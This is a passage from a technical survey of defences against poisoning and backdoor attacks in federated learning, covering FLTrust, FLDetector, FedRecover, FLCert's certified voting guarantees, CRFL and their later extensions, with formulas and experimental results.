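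*Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested FLTrust on fine-tuning, in which ten clients adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch. A backdoor attack almost never succeeded until all ten clients were malicious, when it succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 55% under FedAvg. FLTrust did not reduce accuracy when there was no attack. Every client, honest or malicious, received a positive trust score in every round, so FLTrust never excluded anyone, and its protection came from smaller weights and the limit on length. With half the clients malicious, the attack's success rate was still rising near the end, from 3.0% in round 40 to 4.0% in round 50, and might have gone higher in a longer run.

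The main practical objection to FLTrust is still that the server needs clean data. Some newer defences have the same requirement. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) also assumed a trusted dataset, and suggested that a trusted client could supply it by temporarily acting as the server. This is plausible for hospitals that know one another, but harder for a phone keyboard, whose users write about all kinds of subjects in many languages. Cao next worked on defences that do not need clean data on the server.

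### FLDetector

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, compared each client with its own past. An honest client computes every update from the same data, so its next update should follow fairly predictably from its last one and from how the global model has moved since. A malicious client that makes up its updates will usually break this pattern. The server predicts client $i$'s update in round $t$ as

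$$\hat{g}_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + H\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

where $H$ is an estimate of how much updates change when the global model moves. Suppose a client's last update for a parameter was 0.5, the parameter has since risen by 0.1, and $H$ is −2. The prediction is then 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A client that sends 0.31 looks honest, and one that sends −0.5 does not.

The server estimates a single $H$ for all clients from the previous ten rounds. It averages each client's prediction errors over ten rounds into a suspicion score, then checks statistically whether the scores fall into separate groups. If they do, it splits the clients into two groups, removes the group with the higher scores and restarts training. In the main result, 28 of 100 clients attacked a CIFAR-10 model trained with median aggregation. Accuracy was 27.8% without FLDetector and 65.9% with it, the same as without an attack.

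Detection became less accurate when the clients' data differed too much or when more than 20 to 30 of the 100 clients, depending on the attack, were malicious. According to *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), FLDetector often failed to identify the malicious clients when data was non-IID. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that detection methods in general often flag honest clients as malicious, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks happen together.

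PoisonedFL is hard for FLDetector to detect because its updates are consistent from round to round, which FLDetector treats as a sign of honesty. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, PoisonedFL raised the MNIST error from 5% to 90% even with FLDetector in use. Two attacks from 2021, a year before FLDetector, raised it to 95% or more, though their attackers could see all the genuine updates.

### FedRecover

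Detection takes time, so the attacker may have corrupted the global model before the server removes the malicious clients. Restoring an earlier version is unreliable because the start of the attack is unknown. Retraining from scratch would work, but every phone or other client device would have to repeat all its computation. FedRecover, which Cao and colleagues published in 2023, repairs the model while sparing the clients most of that computation.

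During the original training, the server stores every global model and every client's update. After detection, it starts a new model without the malicious clients and estimates what each remaining client would send. It takes the client's stored update from the same round, $\bar{g}_i$, and corrects it for the difference between the new model $\hat{w}$ and the old one $\bar{w}$:

$$\hat{g}_i = \bar{g}_i + H_i\,(\hat{w} - \bar{w})$$

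This is nearly the same calculation as in FLDetector, except that each client has its own $H_i$. If all clients shared one estimate, the recovered model could be little more accurate than random guessing.

Errors in the estimates would accumulate, so the server still requests real updates from the clients in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that and in the last five. It also requests a real update from a client whenever an estimate looks abnormally large. Over 2,000 rounds, the scheduled requests occur in about 220 rounds, or 11% of the original work.

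The savings in practice were close to that. In one experiment, 40 of 100 clients planted a backdoor in an MNIST model trained with trimmed mean, and it worked every time. FedRecover cut the backdoor's success rate to 1% and left the model with a 7% error rate. Training from scratch gave the same figures, but FedRecover required 88% less work from the clients on average. It also worked when detection was imperfect, except when the server used FedAvg and missed 40% or more of the malicious clients. Cao and colleagues proved that the recovered model stays close to one trained from scratch, but again only for strongly convex losses, and they acknowledged that neural networks may not meet this condition.

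The savings require more storage on the server. With 100 clients and 2,000 rounds, the server must keep 200,000 updates, each as large as the model. *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) criticises existing recovery methods for relying on the full history of every client, and proposes an alternative that needs fewer resources.

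## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

The PoisonedFL attack defeated FLTrust in tests by Xie, Fang and Gong. This is an example of the arms race between attacks and defences that Cao described in the dissertation, *Secure Federated Learning*. A proof that a defence is secure could end that race, because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as few enough clients are malicious.

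Cao's proofs for federated learning rest on majority voting, which he had also used in earlier work. Cao and Gong's 2017 defence took a vote over points near an input, but only experiments supported it. In 2020 Jia, Cao, Wang and Gong studied randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an input. Because the noise follows a known distribution, it is possible to calculate the most that a small change to the input can shift the vote shares. The team extended the existing proofs from the single most likely label to the top k, so a system that suggests five labels can guarantee that a given label stays among them. Jia, Cao and Gong then used bagging to defend against poisoned training data. Bagging trains many models, each on a random subsample of the training examples, and takes a majority vote over their predictions. A few poisoned examples land in only some of the subsamples,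 so they can change only some of the votes.

Bagging's guarantee holds only up to a certain number of poisoned examples, and in federated learning a single malicious client can contribute more than that. The solution was to draw random groups of clients rather than of examples.

### Voting over random groups of clients

In *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2021, Cao, Jia and Gong train many global models and have them vote on the label of each input. The server trains each model using only $k$ of the $n$ clients, chosen at random, and can use any aggregation rule. A malicious client has no influence on models trained without it.

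There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible groups. If $m$ clients are malicious, $\binom{n-m}{k}$ of the groups contain none of them, so the share of groups that the attacker can spoil is

$$q = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Let $p_y$ be the winning label's share of the vote without an attack, and $p_z$ the runner-up's. In the worst case, every spoilt model would have voted for the winner and now votes for the runner-up. The winner's share drops to $p_y - q$ and the runner-up's rises to $p_z + q$. The winner therefore stays ahead as long as

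$$p_y - p_z > 2q = 2 - 2\,\frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The largest $m$ that satisfies this is the input's certified security level. It varies by input because more of the models will give the same label to a neatly written 1 than to a 7 that looks like a 1. Certified accuracy at $m$ is the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly and whose certified security level is at least $m$. Accuracy on the test set can't fall below this share, whatever $m$ malicious clients do.

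Cao and colleagues divided MNIST among 1,000 simulated clients and trained 500 models with FedAvg, each on a group of 10 clients. Certified accuracy was 88% with 20 malicious clients and fell to zero at 61. A single FedAvg model has a certified accuracy of zero with one malicious client.

The figure of 61 follows from the formula. This is what it requires for 1,000 clients and groups of 10:

| Malicious clients | Groups containing at least one | Gap needed between the top two labels |
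|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.4% | 0.3674 |
| 60 | 46.3% | 0.9259 |
| 61 | 46.9% | 0.9373 |

If the server could train a model on every possible group of clients, a unanimous vote would give a gap of 1. But even 100 clients form about 17 trillion groups of 10, so the server has to estimate the vote shares from its 500 models. Cao and colleagues allowed a 0.001 chance that any of the 10,000 test inputs would get a wrong certificate, which leaves an error level of 0.001/10,000 = 10⁻⁷ for each input.

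Suppose all 500 models agree on an input. If the label's true share is $p$, the chance of a unanimous vote is $p^{500}$, which equals 10⁻⁷ when $p$ is about 0.9683. The server can therefore certify a share of 0.9683 for the winner, which leaves at most 0.0317 for the runner-up. The gap is 0.9366, which is enough for 60 malicious clients but slightly too small for 61. A unanimous vote gives the largest possible gap, so certified accuracy with 61 malicious clients is zero.

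Sampling lowers the limit only slightly here. If every group were trained, the limit would be 66 malicious clients, because with 67, more than half of all groups would include at least one. Group size matters far more. Larger groups produce better models but are more likely to include a malicious client, so certified accuracy starts higher and falls faster as the number of malicious clients grows.

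The method's certified accuracy on MNIST was still 83% with 10 malicious clients when the clients' data differed a lot (strongly non-IID). For the phone sensor recordings of 30 people, Cao and colleagues trained a model on each of the 435 possible pairs of clients, so the guarantee had no chance of error. Certified accuracy reached zero at nine malicious clients, when at least one of them would be in 225 of the pairs, more than half.

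### FLCert

FLCert, which Cao and colleagues published in 2022, keeps this method under the name FLCert-P (for "probabilistic") and adds a simpler one, FLCert-D (for "deterministic"). In FLCert-D, the server assigns each client to one of $N$ groups using a hash function, a fixed formula that turns the client's user ID into a group number. Every client belongs to exactly one group, so $m$ malicious clients can corrupt at most $m$ of the $N$ votes.

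The server also fixes the random choices made during training, so a group with no malicious clients produces exactly the same model, and therefore the same vote, whether or not other groups are attacked.

If the winning label has $v_y$ votes and the runner-up $v_z$, the attacker can at worst turn these into $v_y - m$ and $v_z + m$. Suppose that 500 models cast 400 votes for "cat", 60 for "dog" and 40 for other labels. With 169 malicious clients, the result is at worst 231 to 229, and "cat" still wins. With 170, it is a tie at 230. FLCert-D breaks ties in favour of the label that comes first in a fixed list, so the certified security level is 170 if "cat" comes before "dog" and 169 if it comes after. In general it is

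$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{v_y - v_z - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t$ is 1 if the tie-break favours the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

With 500 groups and 100 malicious clients out of 1,000, FLCert-D had a certified accuracy of 81% on MNIST when the data was IID. On the non-IID version, its highest certified accuracy with 100 malicious clients was 74%.

Both figures are much better than the 2021 result, which was zero with 61 or more malicious clients. The improvement comes mainly from using smaller groups, with an average of two clients instead of 10, rather than from hashing. FLCert-D with 500 groups can certify a unanimous vote against up to 250 malicious clients. By the formula for random groups, FLCert-P with groups of two can certify one against up to 270. In the experiments on MNIST, FLCert-D did better when there were few malicious clients and FLCert-P did better when there were many.

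Groups of two are enough for handwritten digits, but harder tasks need more data per model. For CIFAR-10, Cao and colleagues divided 100 clients into 20 groups, which left FLCert-P unable to certify anything. Even if all 20 models agree, the same calculation as before gives a certified share of 0.447, less than half the vote.

Training so many models need not take more work from each client than training one. In the usual setup, a client might take part in 100 of 1,000 rounds. In FLCert-D, it can take part in every round of its own group's training, which needs only about 100 rounds because each model has to fit data from far fewer clients. With the same amount of work per client, certified accuracy on non-IID MNIST with 100 malicious clients was 0.73, almost the maximum. After training, however, the provider has to store 500 models and run all of them for each prediction. Cao and colleagues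 considered this manageable because the models can be compressed and run in parallel. That is plausible for a small image classifier on a server, but much less so for a keyboard that has to predict words on a phone.

### Limits of the guarantee

An attacker can't change a certified label, but the label can still be wrong. If the honest clients' models would have labelled a cat as a dog, FLCert can certify "dog". Certified accuracy therefore counts only the inputs that the vote labels correctly. Even without an attack, FLCert is less accurate than a single model trained on all the clients' data, and its accuracy falls further as the number of groups grows.

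The guarantee covers backdoors. If there are few enough malicious clients, an input carrying the attacker's mark gets the same label as it would have without them. Models trained by honest clients mostly ignore a small mark, so certified accuracy was similar on marked and ordinary inputs.

A more serious problem is that the limit does not grow with the number of clients. With $N$ groups, FLCert-D can never certify a label against more than $N/2$ malicious clients. The experiment with Reddit posts had 80,000 clients and 500 groups, so the limit was 250 malicious clients, or about 0.3% of the total. For a phone keyboard with a billion users, Shejwalkar and colleagues thought that an attacker might realistically control 0.01% of the clients, which is 100,000 phones. To certify anything against that many, FLCert-D would need at least 200,000 groups, each with its own model.

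The proof also covers fake clients, since each one joins a single group, but an attacker who can register a few hundred accounts can exceed any limit that 500 groups allow. FLCert therefore suits a consortium, or a service that checks identities well, better than an open phone app.

An attack that exceeds the limit may still fail, because the proof assumes that one malicious client fully controls its group's model. This is true of FedAvg but too pessimistic for a more robust aggregation rule. Cao and colleagues proved that the random-group method can't have a higher limit unless the proof uses some knowledge of how the models are trained, and they listed not using such knowledge as a limitation of FLCert.

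FLCert with 200 groups was generally more robust to known attacks than a single model when many clients were malicious, but had no advantage when few were. A single model was also robust if the server used FLTrust.

*Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025) reports that an attack developed for another type of federated learning had an "attack impact" of 83% against FLCert on CIFAR-10 with 10% malicious clients, and 87% with 20%. This is compatible with the proof, because 10% would be ten clients in Cao's own CIFAR-10 setup, the most that FLCert can certify with 20 groups even when all the models agree.

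### CRFL and differential privacy

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) offered a different kind of guarantee at about the same time. (Its first author, Chulin Xie, is not the Xie who led the work on PoisonedFL.) In each round, the server limits the size of the global model's parameters and adds random noise to them. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the model, which vote on the label for each input. The proof gives each input a radius, and the label stays the same as long as the attacker's changes to its own training examples are smaller than that radius.

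The proof holds only if all the malicious clients attack together in a single round and train honestly in every other round. The radius also shrinks as they poison more of their data or scale up their updates, both of which the attacker controls. The loss has to be convex, which rules out ordinary neural networks, and Xie and colleagues ran their experiments on logistic regression.

In the FLCert paper, Cao and colleagues objected that a malicious client can change its data without limit, so a single one can break CRFL with an attack outside CRFL's assumptions. They therefore assigned CRFL a certified accuracy of zero with one malicious client. They based this figure on their definition of certified accuracy, which allows any attack, and did not run an attack to obtain it.

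Xie and colleagues pointed out that CRFL trains one model in the normal way, whereas the 2021 voting method needs hundreds of separately trained models. This saves work only during training, because the 1,000 copies still have to vote on every prediction. CRFL was also more accurate than FLCert when there was no attack, even in Cao's own comparison. Xie and colleagues suggested that CRFL's proof could be extended to attackers who strike at fixed intervals.

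Cao's objection is still the stronger argument, because a server can't make malicious clients limit themselves to one round or to small changes. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) supports it with experiments on a real backdoor attack. CRFL could stop the attack when the server added enough noise for the radius to cover the attacker's mark, but the model then lost a lot of accuracy.

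Chulin Xie's next approach, presented in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022), avoids the objection by using differential privacy. The server limits the size of each client's update and adds noise to the total, so that no client's participation can change the trained model much. This protects privacy and also restricts what a malicious client can achieve. The guarantee covers any attack by a limited number of clients, as FLCert's does. More noise helped only up to a point, after which the model became too inaccurate for its predictions to be worth certifying. The method also tolerated fewer malicious clients when the data was more strongly non-IID.

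### Extensions of FLCert in 2025 and 2026

In *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Wang and Gong (2025) applied FLCert-D's method to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The server hashes the participants into groups, each group trains its own policy for choosing actions, and the policies vote. When there is a fixed list of actions, such as "left" and "right", the limit on malicious participants is the same as in FLCert-D. Voting doesn't make sense when an action is a quantity, such as how hard to push, so the server takes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the proposed actions. Fang and colleagues proved that an attack can move this point only by a bounded distance if there are fewer than half as many malicious participants as groups.

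One task in their experiments was to balance a pole on a moving cart. A new attack cut the reward of a single policy trained with a robust rule from 500 to 101, but with voting the reward stayed at 500. The guarantee does not explain this success, because there were nine malicious participants and the five groups could certify an action against two at most. The robust rule inside each group must have provided much of the protection, and the voting method remained vulnerable when the groups used FedAvg instead.

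*CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve how clients are grouped. Random groups work badly when each client has only a few kinds of data. In the paper's experiments, each of 100 clients had images of just two of the ten digits, so a random group of about five clients could easily lack some digits, and its model would never vote for them. In CARVY-FL, every client first trains briefly and sends an update. The server uses these updates to work out which clients have similar data, then spreads similar clients across different groups. Ideally, each group has one client of every type, and so has images of all ten digits.

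On MNIST with 50 training images per client, CARVY-FL's certified accuracy stayed above 80% with up to five malicious clients, compared with two for FLCert-D. Accuracy without an attack was about 90% for both. On Fashion-MNIST, CARVY-FL also tolerated up to about twice as many malicious clients as FLCert-D. In two of CARVY-FL's 40 trials on that dataset, the server misidentified which clients were similar and formed 25 groups instead of 20. This lowered certified accuracy, though it remained above FLCert-D's.

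The improvement weakens the guarantee. In FLCert-D, a client can't affect the grouping because the hash depends only on its ID. In CARVY-FL the grouping depends on what the clients send, and Nakada and colleagues acknowledged that a malicious client could manipulate its update to influence where the server puts it. False updates could also change how the server sorts the honest clients, but FLCert-D's proof requires groups without malicious clients to be identical with and without an attack. Nakada and colleagues calculated certified accuracy from groups formed with no malicious clients present, so their figures are guaranteed only if the attacker behaves honestly until the groups are fixed.
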